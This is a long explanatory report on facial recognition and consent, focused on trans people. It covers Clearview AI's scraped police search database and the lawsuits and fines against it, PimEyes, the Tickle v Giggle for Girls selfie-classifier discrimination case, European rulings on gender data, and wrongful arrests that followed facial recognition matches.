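Consent forms for a face dataset don't cover the people on whom a company later uses its software. A test on 1,981 participants might help a developer decide that a product is ready for cameras that scan millions of passers-by. The participants agreed to the use of their own photographs, but they could not consent for the passers-by. A trans woman walking past such a camera has not consented to being scanned, whether the developer paid for its test pictures or scraped them.

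### Whether marginalised groups should be included

Xiang argues that fairness has to begin with the data, because developers cannot fully repair the effects of bad data afterwards. Ricanek defended the Wilmington dataset with a related argument, that researchers must help ensure that facial recognition does not fail minorities. NIST found that one algorithm falsely matched older Nigerian women more than 200 times as often as young Polish men.

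Adding faces may not be enough to remove such gaps. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* trained its models on a dataset balanced across four ethnic groups but still proposed a further method to reduce differences between the groups, which suggests that balancing the data did not eliminate them.

Nabil Hassein, a Black technologist, took the opposite side in his 2017 essay *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*. He argued that Black people had no reason to help improve a technology that the state would use to watch them. Scheuerman and colleagues similarly warned in their 2019 study that software trained to recognise trans people could out them. Scheuerman later joined the FHIBE team and told Sony AI that using pronouns instead of sex or gender identity helped protect participants.

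Hassein is right that accuracy can increase the power of the police over a group. If Black people are overrepresented in a gallery, software that misses fewer correct matches will find more of them. But poor accuracy is unreliable protection, because software that fails to recognise a wanted person can also falsely match a bystander. A search with no threshold still gives the police a list of faces, and they may act on a wrong one. Staying out of a dataset built with consent also would not keep a group's faces out of scraped datasets.

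How a face dataset affects trans people depends a lot on which photographs it contains. Current portraits could help developers test whether phones and passport gates recognise trans users. Pairs of pictures from before and after transition would also help developers link people to a past they had kept private. The case for including current portraits is therefore stronger, provided the people in them agree.

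Through its terms of use, Sony tries to limit FHIBE's dangers while keeping its benefits. Users may not identify participants or infer their gender or race, and may not use the photographs to test tools for law enforcement or certain high-risk immigration tools. The ban on testing law enforcement tools respects participants who do not want to help the police, but it also prevents a police supplier from using FHIBE to find out whether its product fails more often on darker-skinned people.

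The separation is incomplete because the same face-matching software can serve many purposes. A developer could use FHIBE to find and fix errors in a system for unlocking phones, then sell a version of that system to a police force. Sony records who downloads the dataset and their stated purpose, but does not monitor how they use it.

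## Clearview AI and the scraping of photographs for police searches

Clearview AI, a company in New York, has copied more than 70 billion images from the internet and charges police to search them by face. It did not ask the people pictured for permission, whereas Sony AI recruited 1,981 people and had each sign a form. A traditional police gallery mostly holds photographs of people officers have arrested, but Clearview's may include anyone who has appeared on a public web page, even if someone else posted the picture.

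### From a web page to a police search

*In re Clearview AI* (Hamilton, 2026), a US appeals court ruling, describes the product as "a search engine for faces". Clearview's programs scrape photographs from public websites, including social media. Its software turns each face into a template, which the company calls a facial vector, and keeps a link to the page the picture came from. To identify a stranger, an officer uploads a photograph, such as a frame from a shop's security camera. The software makes a template from it, compares this with the stored templates and returns the faces it classifies as the same person, with links to their source pages.

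The officer can often read a person's name on the page, in a caption or a staff list, so Clearview doesn't need to know it. Hamilton notes that the pages can also reveal a person's relationships, politics and religion.

Clearview's gallery held 3 billion images in early 2020, according to Fortune (2020), and 50 billion by June 2024. Biometric Update's company profile, *Clearview AI*, now lists more than 70 billion. That is an average of over eight pictures for every person alive, though some people must have hundreds and others none.

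Hoan Ton-That, Clearview's co-founder and then its chief executive, told Biometric Update that adding photographs improves the chance of a correct match. This is plausible, since a new picture may show a face from a better angle. But adding photographs also adds strangers who look like the person being searched for. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of 70 billion images would return 70,000 false matches on average. Some false matches have led police to arrest the wrong person.

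### Who uses it

Clearview's early customers included private companies, among them Walmart and the NBA, according to Fortune. The department store Macy's became a defendant in one of the lawsuits because it had used the service. Clearview now serves only government agencies and their contractors. IAPP (2022), an association of privacy professionals, reported 3,100 American law enforcement clients, including the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images* reported that police had run two million searches by June 2024, about twice as many as a year earlier.

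Some of Clearview's customers are small. Pipitone found in *BNA Police Have Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition Since 2020* that the police at Nashville's airport have used Clearview since May 2020. Kimery (2026) reports in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that the Bureau of Indian Affairs, a federal agency that serves Native American communities, sought six accounts for missing-person investigations.

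Immigration agencies are among Clearview's larger customers. Immigration and Customs Enforcement has a $9.2 million contract. In February 2026 Customs and Border Protection signed an agreement for "tactical targeting" and "strategic counter-network analysis", according to ID Tech Wire's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection signs Clearview AI deal for tactical targeting* (2026). The second phrase suggests the agency wants to map groups of people as well as identify individual suspects. Clearview searches are separate from the phone app that immigration officers use to scan faces in the street.

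### The company's defence

Clearview's main defence is that it collects only pictures that anyone can already see. It also argues that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US, covers a search engine that gathers and analyses public information, so a state cannot make it ask permission first. Clearview's lawyers included Floyd Abrams, who helped defend the New York Times in the Pentagon Papers case.

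The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which sued Clearview in Illinois in 2020, replied that the state's law regulates the capture of body measurements and does not directly regulate speech. In August 2021 the judge refused to dismiss the case. The parties later settled, so the free-speech argument did not go to trial. DAIL's *ACLU v Clearview AI, Inc*, an entry in a database of AI lawsuits, summarises both sides' arguments.

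The company also points to solved crimes. According to Hamilton, the judge who first heard a later class action accepted that the database had helped solve crimes and clear people wrongly accused, though she was also concerned about excessive surveillance and racial inequity. The size of the benefit is harder to establish. Two million searches show that police find the tool useful enough to keep using, but they don't measure how often it leads police to the right person, or how often a search of existing police photographs would have done the same.

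### Illinois's written-consent rule

Illinois has one of the strictest American laws on face data. The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) forbids a private company to collect a scan of someone's face geometry unless it first tells them in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and gets their written consent. The company may not sell or otherwise profit from the scan, even if the person agrees. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue it without waiting for a regulator, and can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or their actual losses if those are greater.

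Clearview argued that the Act does not regulate photographs. The Act excludes photographs from its definition of a biometric identifier but includes scans of face geometry, which Clearview makes from each photograph. This is also a good answer to the defence that the images are public, because someone who posts a portrait has published only the picture, and the scan did not exist until Clearview made it.

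In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan was a separate violation of the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), so a worker who clocked in by fingerprint could seek damages for hundreds of violations a year. The legislature amended the Act in August 2024 to count repeated collection of the same data from the same person in the same way as one violation. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the new limit to pending cases (Sidley, *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively*, 2026).

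Even with the limit, the Act could bankrupt Clearview. If the company owed $1,000 to each of Illinois's roughly 12.7 million residents, the total would be $12.7 billion. A January 2024 estimate put the company's value at about $225 million.

However, the Act does not apply to state or local agencies, or to contractors while they work for those agencies. A company that scraped faces for a chain of shops would need a written release from everyone in the pictures, but it could argue that it needed none if it did the same for a sheriff.

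### The 2022 settlement

The ACLU sued Clearview AI alongside groups representing survivors of domestic and sexual violence, undocumented immigrants, and current and former sex workers. *Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric Privacy Law*, published by the ACLU, describes these people as uniquely harmed by face surveillance. For example, an abusive former partner could use a photograph to find someone who had moved away and changed their name.

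The case ended in May 2022 without any admission by Clearview. Under the ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release*, the company may not give private companies or individuals access to its database anywhere in the United States, unless it meets the Illinois consent rule or one of the Act's exemptions applies. It also agreed that for five years, until May 2027, it would keep the service from state and local agencies in Illinois and filter out photographs with Illinois location data. Federal agencies may use the service even in Illinois.

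The settlement did little to establish consent. Clearview agreed to delete the templates it had made while it still had private customers, but it could make them again under the exemption for government contractors. According to the agreement, Clearview might already have done so.

Illinois residents gained only an opt-out form. They send Clearview a photograph, and the company uses it to block search results that show them and to avoid collecting more photographs of them, "to the best of Clearview's ability". It may not use the photograph for anything else, except to meet its duties in a lawsuit. People who have never heard of Clearview cannot use the form, and the company had to spend only $50,000 on advertising it, less than half a cent per resident.

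### A share in the company as compensation

After the New York Times exposed Clearview in January 2020, people across the country filed class actions, which are lawsuits on behalf of everyone in the same position. A judicial panel sent eleven of them to one federal court in Illinois. The mediator, a retired judge, found that Clearview could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars, so the plaintiffs' lawyers negotiated for a share of the company instead.

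In March 2025 the district court approved a settlement under which the class would receive the value of a 23 per cent stake in Clearview if the company was sold or listed on a stock exchange. A court-appointed official could instead sell the stake, or demand 17 per cent of the company's revenue since the approval. The stake was worth about $51.75 million at the company's 2024 valuation.

Each class member in Illinois would receive ten shares of the money, each member in California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one. If all of the roughly 340 million US residents had claimed, the payments would have been about 71 cents, 36 cents and 7 cents respectively, before lawyers' fees. Far fewer people would have claimed, so the actual payments would have been larger.

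The settlement did not require Clearview to stop scraping or accept any new limits on its business. Two class members, represented by the consumer group Public Citizen, objected that it made people endorse the activity they had sued over, since they would receive more money if the company grew. A coalition of states supported them. The states argued that Clearview should at least offer everyone in the country an opt-out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025).

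This settlement is no longer in force. On 13 July 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit overturned its approval because nobody had separately represented the people who stood to get only one share. All eight original class representatives had refused the deal, and the lead lawyers had replaced them with four others, all from states with larger payouts.

The objectors won on procedural grounds, but the court rejected their objections to the substance of the settlement. It held that a settlement could be fair without an order to stop scraping, and that victims could be paid with a stake in the company. Hamilton called the nationwide claim speculative and wrote that the objectors had identified no statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violated. In other words, no law clearly required the company to ask most Americans for permission. The case has gone back to the district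 court, where the parties may try again to settle. A separate lawsuit in California is due to go to a jury trial on 1 March 2027, according to Biometric Update.

### Why European regulators found breaches

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis before it handles personal data, which includes a photograph of an identifiable person. A template made from the photograph to identify that person is biometric data. Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data to identify someone, as it prohibits processing health records, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

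The exception for data that a person has "manifestly" made public does not seem to cover Clearview's database, because employers, newspapers and friends post many of the pictures, and even people who post their own have not published a template. The Dutch regulator concluded that Clearview could not rely on any of the exceptions, DIGIT reports. EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*, a notice from the board that coordinates Europe's data protection authorities, also cites the duties to tell people that a company holds their data, to give them access to it and to appoint a representative in the EU.

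| Country | Fine | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | £7.5 million | 2022 |
| Italy | €20 million | 2022 |
| Greece | €20 million | 2022 |
| France | €20 million, plus €5.2 million for not complying | 2022 and 2023 |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million | 2024 |

The fines within the EU add up to about €96 million. Clearview has not paid them, according to the Austrian privacy group noyb, as Foo and Marchandon reported for Reuters in October 2025. The company has no office in the EU, and American courts do not usually collect fines for foreign regulators. Its chief legal officer called the Dutch decision "unlawful" and "unenforceable", according to Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*. But Clearview did not file an objection with the Dutch regulator, so it lost its right to appeal, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands' DPA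 fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*.

Regulators have found it easier to act against organisations that use Clearview than against the company. Sweden's data protection regulator fined the Swedish police in 2021 for running searches on Clearview, and the Dutch regulator has warned that organisations in the Netherlands would break the law by using it.

Two further attempts target the people who run the company. The Dutch regulator said in 2024 that it would investigate whether it could fine Clearview's directors personally. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, where some GDPR violations are crimes that can lead to prison (Reuters, *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations*, 2025). Noyb's founder, Max Schrems, said in a statement quoted by PPC Land that "we even run cross-border criminal procedures for stolen bikes". A conviction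 could make it risky for executives to travel to Europe. In June 2026 the Czech journalist Vlačihová wrote in *60 miliard tváří* ("60 billion faces") that Clearview was a test of whether Europe could enforce the GDPR, and that the test was not going well.

### The British dispute over foreign police work

In Britain the argument is about whether data protection law applies to Clearview at all. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that the company has no presence in the country and no British police customers, but it collects pictures of people who live there. Britain's version of the GDPR, which it kept after leaving the EU, applies to a foreign company if its use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain.

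In October 2023 a tribunal ruled in Clearview's favour. It accepted that the company's activities were close enough to monitoring, but ruled that the law did not cover them because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement and government agencies. The Upper Tribunal, a higher court, overturned that ruling in October 2025. ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), a statement by the regulator that had imposed the fine, says the decision confirms that foreign companies must follow British law if they monitor people in Britain.

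Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out three questions for the judges, using a summary by Privacy International, a campaign group that opposes the company. The first is whether Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour. If it does, it loses the appeal. If it doesn't, the judges must decide whether its work relates to monitoring by its customers and, if so, whether that work is exempt from the law because the customers are foreign states. Privacy International argues that a private company cannot claim the protection that international law gives to governments.

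Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview denies its technology monitors behaviour and says an order to delete data could end its business. The denial is reasonable in part, because a single match to a passport-style portrait tells an officer who someone is but little about what they do. But many results also show where a person has been and with whom, and an officer can repeat the search whenever new pictures appear. The company's fear of deletion is also understandable, because a face does not show which country a person lives in.

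No judgment had been reported by early December 2026. If Clearview loses, it can still contest the fine itself before the lower tribunal, so the £7.5 million would not be due immediately. If it wins, a company abroad could collect images of the faces of people in Britain for foreign police without having to follow British data protection law.

### PimEyes and the EU's ban on scraping

PimEyes, a face search engine that began in Poland, lets anyone upload a photo of a face and see similar faces from across the web. Subscribers also get links to the pages. The company tells people to search only for themselves, but has relied on their word that they are doing so. In 2024 two Harvard students filmed strangers through camera glasses, ran the faces through PimEyes, used a language model to extract names from the pages it found, and then looked up home addresses.

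Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security footage. "Untargeted" means gathering whatever faces a program comes across, rather than looking for pictures of a particular person. The ban has no exception for the police. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

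The ban would not have stopped every face collection made without consent. The European Commission's guidelines exclude from the ban databases that nobody uses to recognise people, such as pictures gathered only to train or test a model. A research dataset like MegaFace could therefore fall outside it, though the GDPR would still apply.

The ban may also not cover Clearview. The GDPR can apply to a foreign company because the people it monitors are in Europe. Whether the AI Act applies depends mainly on whether a company offers its system in the EU or someone uses the results there, and Clearview says it does no business there and runs no searches for European police. The ban is easier to apply to PimEyes because people in the EU can use it. Neither company is known to have been fined under the ban.

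### What a search can reveal about a trans person

If police photograph a trans woman at a demonstration and upload her face to Clearview, the results might include her current employer's website and a school sports page from fifteen years earlier, with a boy's name in the caption. The officer would then know her former name without having asked whether she was trans, and perhaps without having any reason to care. The woman might never find out that the search took place.

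Police could plausibly out a trans person through a Clearview search, though there is no well-documented case of this. That is weak reassurance, because officers rarely publish their search results and the people who appear in them usually cannot see them. Without documented cases, nobody can say how often it happens.

The risk depends partly on whether the software can match faces across transition, which no public test has measured with current systems and real photographs. A very large gallery makes this easier because many trans people have pictures online from several stages of transition, and a transition video can put all the stages on one page. The software may therefore not have to match the newest face to the oldest. It could match a current portrait to one taken two years into hormone treatment, and an officer could then use the older picture for a second search.

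In a September 2026 article, *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*, Lacsina reports that Clearview is also testing a tool that takes a face match and searches for the person's possible addresses, employers, associates and aliases. For many trans people, an "alias" would be the name their parents gave them. An officer who saw that name listed as an alias might suspect them of hiding their identity.

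ID Tech Wire's *Clearview AI* describes a search whose results included pictures of a different man and his family, which ended up attached to the wrong person in Homeland Security's internal databases. The case was not about gender, but a trans person whose documents already disagree about their name or sex could find such an error especially hard to correct.

Opting out can also be harder for trans people. If the software fails to match a person's current face with their earlier one, sending Clearview a recent photograph will block only the recent pictures. To block the older ones, they would have to send an old photograph too, revealing to the company that both show the same person.

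PimEyes is probably a more immediate danger than Clearview to someone who has not told colleagues or neighbours that they are trans. Clearview's 2022 settlement keeps its service from private individuals in the United States, but a suspicious colleague could photograph the person at work and search for the photo on PimEyes. That colleague would also have more reason than most police officers to look for an old name and pass it on.

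## Giggle for Girls, an app that checked selfies for gender

The Australian app Giggle for Girls ran its users' selfies through a gender classifier and turned away anyone it labelled a man. It didn't ask for their names, whereas a Clearview search tries to find out who someone is. Roxanne Tickle, a trans woman, passed the check in February 2021 but lost access months later, after a person looked at the same picture. She sued, and in May 2026 an appeal court ruled that the company had directly discriminated against her.

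### How the app checked a selfie

Sall Grover thought of the app after therapy for sexual abuse, where she learned the value of a strong support network. The trial judgment, *Tickle v Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd (No 2)* (Bromwich, 2024), describes her plan for an online refuge where women could avoid harassment, stalking and unwanted sexual pictures. Users could look for flatmates or work, join discussions, or use a lesbian dating section. A test version appeared in February 2020, and by September 2021 the app had about 20,000 users.

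The terms of use required users to be female. To register, a person gave a phone number, chose a username and took a selfie. Software from the company Kairos then classified the face as female or male. People classified as female could join, and the others saw a message telling them to try again.

Kairos's software supposedly had an accuracy of 94 per cent. Grover said she had chosen that level so that fewer women would be refused over a poor selfie, which suggests the figure was a threshold she could adjust. A lenient setting lets in more men. Between 50 and 5,000 people tried to join each day. If 5,000 men applied in one day and the software misclassified 6 per cent of them, it would admit 300.

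Grover, her mother and a friend therefore took turns looking through the selfies the software had accepted, and blocked anyone who looked male to them. Bromwich concluded that Grover had probably done most of this herself.

### How Tickle lost her access

Tickle had lived as a woman since about 2017 and had surgery in 2019. Her birth certificate had listed her as female since September 2020. After the software admitted her, she read posts and joined a few groups, but she found few people to connect with and lost interest. In September or early October 2021, she discovered she could no longer post or comment.

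Grover didn't remember blocking her, but agreed that she would have done so because the person in the selfie looked male to her. Bromwich thought a backlog of selfies probably explained the delay of about seven months.

Tickle emailed to ask what had happened. Grover apologised and asked for Tickle's phone number to look into it. After Tickle called and texted, Grover told her father that a man had contacted her, and on his advice she blocked the number. Tickle complained to the Australian Human Rights Commission that December. Grover took the app offline in August 2022 and said she would not reopen it unless she could lawfully exclude everyone who was male at birth.

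### Direct and indirect discrimination

Since 2013, Australia's Sex Discrimination Act has prohibited service providers from discriminating on the basis of gender identity. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of their gender identity, or because of a characteristic associated with people who share it. Indirect discrimination means imposing a condition that disadvantages people of one gender identity, even if the condition appears neutral.

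In August 2024 Bromwich found that Giggle had indirectly discriminated against Tickle by requiring users to look like cis women in their photographs, which disadvantaged trans women who did not. He rejected the claim of direct discrimination because Tickle had not proved that Grover knew she was trans. He awarded Tickle A$10,000 but did not order an apology, since it would inevitably have been insincere.

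This reasoning put a reviewer who made a snap judgment from a face in a better legal position than one who had found out whom she was excluding. Both sides appealed, and three judges of the same court removed that advantage on 15 May 2026. Perry, Abraham and Kennett (2026), in *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle*, point out that the Act's definition of gender identity includes a person's gender-related appearance. Tickle therefore didn't have to prove what Grover knew. If the law required that proof, trans people might have to disclose their identity to gain protection, and a company that denied trans women were women might never be liable for excluding them.

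Giggle argued that it had excluded Tickle because it perceived her as male, and that her gender identity played no part. It compared her with a cis man, whom it would also have excluded, and argued that she had not been treated worse. The judges instead compared her with a cis woman, who would have kept her access. They found two acts of direct discrimination, excluding Tickle and refusing to readmit her, and raised the award to A$20,000, including A$8,000 for conduct by Grover that had made the harm worse.

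On 10 September 2026 the High Court, Australia's highest, refused to hear a further appeal, which ended the litigation (Watson, 2026, *High Court rejects Sall Grover appeal in long-running gender case*). Tickle hoped the decision would be a "beacon of light" for trans people (Watson, 2026, *Roxanne Tickle responds to High Court ruling*).

### The case for a women-only app

Grover argued mainly that some women need a space without anyone who was male at birth. A woman who joins such an app after a sexual assault may not feel safe with someone she perceives as male, whatever their birth certificate says, even if she is not hostile to trans people. Fourteen women, most of them users of the app, gave written evidence about the importance of female-only spaces. Helen Joyce of the British campaign group Sex Matters added that such spaces protect women from assault and harassment, give them privacy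 and dignity, and let them organise among themselves.

Grover also had practical reasons to check who was joining. Soon after the test version appeared, before the Kairos software was in place, the app received more than 5,000 applications from people she judged to be male. Some men managed to create profiles. Bromwich noted that her count might include trans women, but he accepted that her beliefs were sincere.

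The company's best legal argument was the defence of "special measures", which the Act allows for achieving real equality between men and women. Bromwich thought this defence might well have succeeded against a cis man who wanted to join. Under the Act, a special measure does not count as any of several listed kinds of discrimination, including gender identity discrimination. Law and Religion Australia's *Routine name check of transgender person unlawful* (2026), which also comments on the High Court's decision, argues that Parliament therefore meant the defence to apply to every kind listed, and that the appeal court conceded its narrower reading was not the most natural one.

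The courts matched each purpose with the kind of discrimination it corresponds to, so a measure to promote equality between men and women is a defence only to a claim of sex discrimination. This reading is sensible because the same list includes discrimination over sexual orientation and pregnancy, and on Giggle's reading a service for women might also have a defence for turning away lesbians or pregnant women.

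Tickle argued that she was a woman, in her daily life and in law, and that the app was for women. She and Grover had discussed the issue in a Twitter exchange in January 2021 about a women's swimming baths in Sydney. Tickle wrote that it was "actually terrifying to go swimming as a trans woman". Grover replied that she had empathy for this, but that trans women should find companionship and safety with one another. A small group would then have to set up its own version of every women's service or go without.

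The rulings leave some disputes over women's spaces open. Giggle relied on none of the Act's general exemptions, which include one for services that can only be provided to one sex, and organisations can also apply for their own exemptions. The High Court commented only on special measures and left the meaning of "sex" in the Act for another case. In Britain, the Supreme Court ruled in April 2025 that "sex" in the Equality Act means biological sex, so a court there might rule differently on a similar app. Perry and colleagues stress that they were applying the Act, not deciding whether it was desirable. Anyone who wants women's services in Australia to have more freedom to exclude trans women has a better chance of persuading Parliament than of winning with Giggle's arguments in the lower federal courts, which must follow the appeal ruling.

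### What a selfie could not show

Sparke Helmore's *Not a giggling matter*, a law firm's note on the case, describes the "human in the loop" as part of the problem. Companies often offer human review as a safeguard against software mistakes, but here the software let Tickle in and the reviewer removed her.

Grover wanted to know a person's sex at birth, while Tickle relied on her gender identity and legal sex. A selfie shows none of these, so the software's result and the reviewer's decision were both guesses based on appearance, and they differed.

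Looking at faces was a poor way to enforce even Grover's own rule. A cis woman with a masculine face could lose her account, and a trans woman whom strangers took for cis could keep hers. Giggle told the appeal court that trans men were welcome, but one with a beard would probably have failed both checks. The software was especially unsuited to the task, since the commercial classifiers tested in 2019 labelled most photographs of trans women "female".

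Documents would not have solved the problem either. Tickle's birth certificate listed her as female, and Grover did not accept it. To enforce a rule about sex at birth, the app would have needed original birth records, which few women would want to send to a social media company. It could instead have asked people whether they were women and removed those who harassed others. This would not satisfy a user who wants to exclude everyone who was male at birth, but a small company can apply such a rule using what it can see.

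The appeal ruling may also matter for fully automated checks. If a company can directly discriminate against a trans woman without knowing she is trans, it could be liable when its classifier rejects her, even if no employee sees her picture. The judges did not have to decide this, because the software had accepted Tickle.

### Identity checks that lock people out

A face check can exclude trans people without classifying their gender. In 2016 Uber introduced a verification system that compares a selfie taken before a driver starts work with a photograph on file. CNBC reported in August 2018 that Uber had suspended trans drivers whose appearance had changed during transition, after their selfies failed to match. After such a false non-match, a driver loses income until someone at the company restores the account.

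This problem is easier to fix than Giggle's. The driver and Uber agree on what the check is for, and a recent reference photograph can solve the problem without anyone needing to know the driver's gender. A new selfie would not have helped Tickle meet Grover's rule. But drivers need a quick way to replace the photograph, and they may have to explain to a stranger why their face has changed. The 2018 reports don't show how common the lockouts were, and newer software may handle changes from hormone treatment better.

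Similar disputes have arisen over race. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Britain, lost access to his Uber Eats account in 2021 after the company said his selfies did not match. Uber Eats settled his discrimination claim in 2024 but denied that automated face verification was the reason he lost access.

Since 2025, laws in Britain and Australia have made age checks much more common online. Some services estimate a user's age from a selfie, and others ask for an identity document, which can show a trans person's former name or an outdated sex marker. Many of the published concerns about trans users being locked out are warnings rather than documented cases. The danger of storing selfies and identity documents is better documented. In July 2025 hackers obtained about 13,000 of them from Tea, an American app that used them to verify that its users were women. That October the chat service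 Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to appeal decisions about their age.

An identity check can also reveal that someone is trans without using a photograph. In September 2026 a tribunal in New South Wales found indirect discrimination and awarded A$35,000 to a health worker, known as HGY, who had applied for an internal transfer. A standard check required HGY to give any previous names. Those names were typically female and HGY's current names were typically male, so the answer revealed to a colleague who would sit on the interview panel that HGY was trans. Law and Religion Australia considers the decision wrong, and stresses that the tribunal did not hold that using a trans person's former name is always unlawful. An employer may have good reason to check a criminal record under an earlier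 name, but the person checking it doesn't have to be on the interview panel.

### Two European rulings on gender data

In *Mousse* (January 2025), the EU's Court of Justice approached a similar problem through data protection law, asking first whether an organisation needs to know a person's gender at all. A French association that defends LGBT rights had challenged SNCF Connect for requiring rail customers to choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame" on its website.

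The GDPR allows a company to use personal data that it needs to perform a contract. The court held that the data must be objectively indispensable for this, and that a customer's title is not, because the railway can use a neutral greeting. The company pointed out that some night trains had carriages reserved for women, but the court said this could not justify collecting the title of every customer, including those travelling by day.

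A company can sometimes rely on its "legitimate interests" instead. It must tell customers what those interests are when it collects their data, and it must use no more data than strictly necessary. Even then, the customers' rights may outweigh the company's interests, particularly if there is a risk of discrimination over gender identity.

*Mousse* would not automatically stop a women-only app in Europe from asking about gender, because gender matters more to that service than to a train journey.

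The second case, *Deldits*, concerned an error in a public register. Hungary granted an Iranian trans man refugee status in 2014, partly on the basis of medical evidence that he was trans, but the asylum register recorded him as female. In 2022 he asked the authorities to correct the entry, and they refused because he had not proved that he had undergone gender reassignment surgery.

In March 2025 the court ruled that the GDPR's right to have inaccurate data corrected applies to gender in a public register. Whether an entry is accurate depends on why the authority collected it. If the purpose was to identify the person, the relevant gender appears to be the one he lives in rather than the one assigned at birth. Authorities may ask for reasonable evidence, but they may not demand surgery, because that would violate the rights to physical integrity and private life. Hungary had abolished legal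 gender recognition in 2020, and the judges held that it could not use the lack of a procedure as a reason to keep the wrong entry.

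## Wrongful arrests after facial recognition searches

Police in the United States have arrested at least 16 people for crimes they did not commit after a facial recognition search wrongly pointed to them. One was released after 11 hours, and another spent 17 months in jail. Nearly all the searches were retrospective, meaning someone searched a gallery with a still image after the crime.

### From a security camera to an arrest warrant

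In August 2024 police arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, and accused him of trying to lure a girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. He says he had never visited the city. ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in his lawsuit against the police, describes the investigation step by step. It gives his side of the case, and some details are his lawyers' inferences.

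The investigation started with a poor picture of the suspect, whose face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. An officer had used his phone to photograph the restaurant's computer screen, and the lawyers believe that police searched with those photographs instead of a copy of the video. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search for the smaller force. It has access to a statewide gallery that held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, including driving-licence photographs, whose subjects had not agreed to appear in criminal searches.

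A gallery that large will usually contain a lookalike. A sergeant told the investigator that the photographs showed "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. That score did not mean Dillon was 93 per cent likely to be the man. The lawyers found no sign that the investigator asked how many other candidates the software had returned or how they had scored.

Police then put Dillon's picture in a photo line-up. In the usual American line-up, a witness looks at six photographs, one of the suspect and five of "fillers", people the police know to be innocent. The witness was the restaurant's manager, and nobody showed the photographs to the girl. The manager had been busy that night and had not heard everything the man said to the girl, but she knew him as a regular customer. She was "100% percent sure" that the man was Dillon.

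Finally, the investigator applied for a warrant. A judge can grant one only on probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime. The investigator wrote in the application that the manager had picked the same man as the software, but did not mention that the suspect was a regular customer or that Dillon lived 300 miles away. The application also left out a check of licence-plate cameras, which had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the time of the incident, and a phone call in which he denied everything and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose.

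The judge signed the warrant. Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

### The Detroit arrests and the 2024 settlement

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 over watches stolen from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the search behind his arrest. State police searched 49 million photographs with a frame from the shop's video. The software returned 243 candidates, and an examiner chose the ninth, an outdated driving-licence photograph of Williams. A security contractor then picked him from a photo line-up. She had watched the video but had not seen the theft in person, so she had no memory of the thief and could only compare pictures, as the software had done.

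Three years later the same force arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking and held her for 11 hours. She was eight months pregnant, but the victim had not mentioned pregnancy when describing the robber. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, security footage showed that the robber was not pregnant. Argueta and colleagues report that the facial recognition search returned an old police photograph of Woodruff. For the line-up, police used an old licence photograph although a newer one existed, and the victim picked it. Woodruff sued and lost in 2025.

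Williams settled his lawsuit in June 2024. Under the settlement, Detroit police may not arrest anyone based only on a facial recognition result, or only on a result followed by a line-up. Before holding the line-up, they need independent evidence that links the person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's risks and to review cases since 2017 in which police used it to obtain a warrant. A court can enforce the agreement for four years.

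Indiana has since passed a similar law, which forbids a line-up unless police have evidence against the suspect besides the facial recognition search. Such a rule would probably have prevented both Detroit arrests, since police seem to have based each line-up on the search.

### Seventeen months in jail in St. Louis

Christopher Gatlin's case shows the damage a bad line-up can do. Police in St. Louis ran a facial recognition search on a grainy picture of a hooded man with part of his face covered, who had taken part in a brutal assault. The search returned Gatlin as a possible match. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that a police camera had recorded a detective steering the victim, who had suffered a brain injury, towards Gatlin's photograph.

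Gatlin spent 17 months in jail and took about two years to clear his name. The ACLU dates his arrest to August 2021. The Federation of American Scientists gives 2020, which is probably the year of the assault.

### Two more arrests in Jacksonville

In June 2026, as Dillon's lawsuit began, reporters revealed that the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had also arrested Jalil Richardson, who lives in Charlotte, North Carolina. WSOC-TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice* reports that a deputy investigating a stolen car ran a facial recognition search using images from a security video and a fake Georgia identity card. The software gave Richardson a score of 85 per cent.

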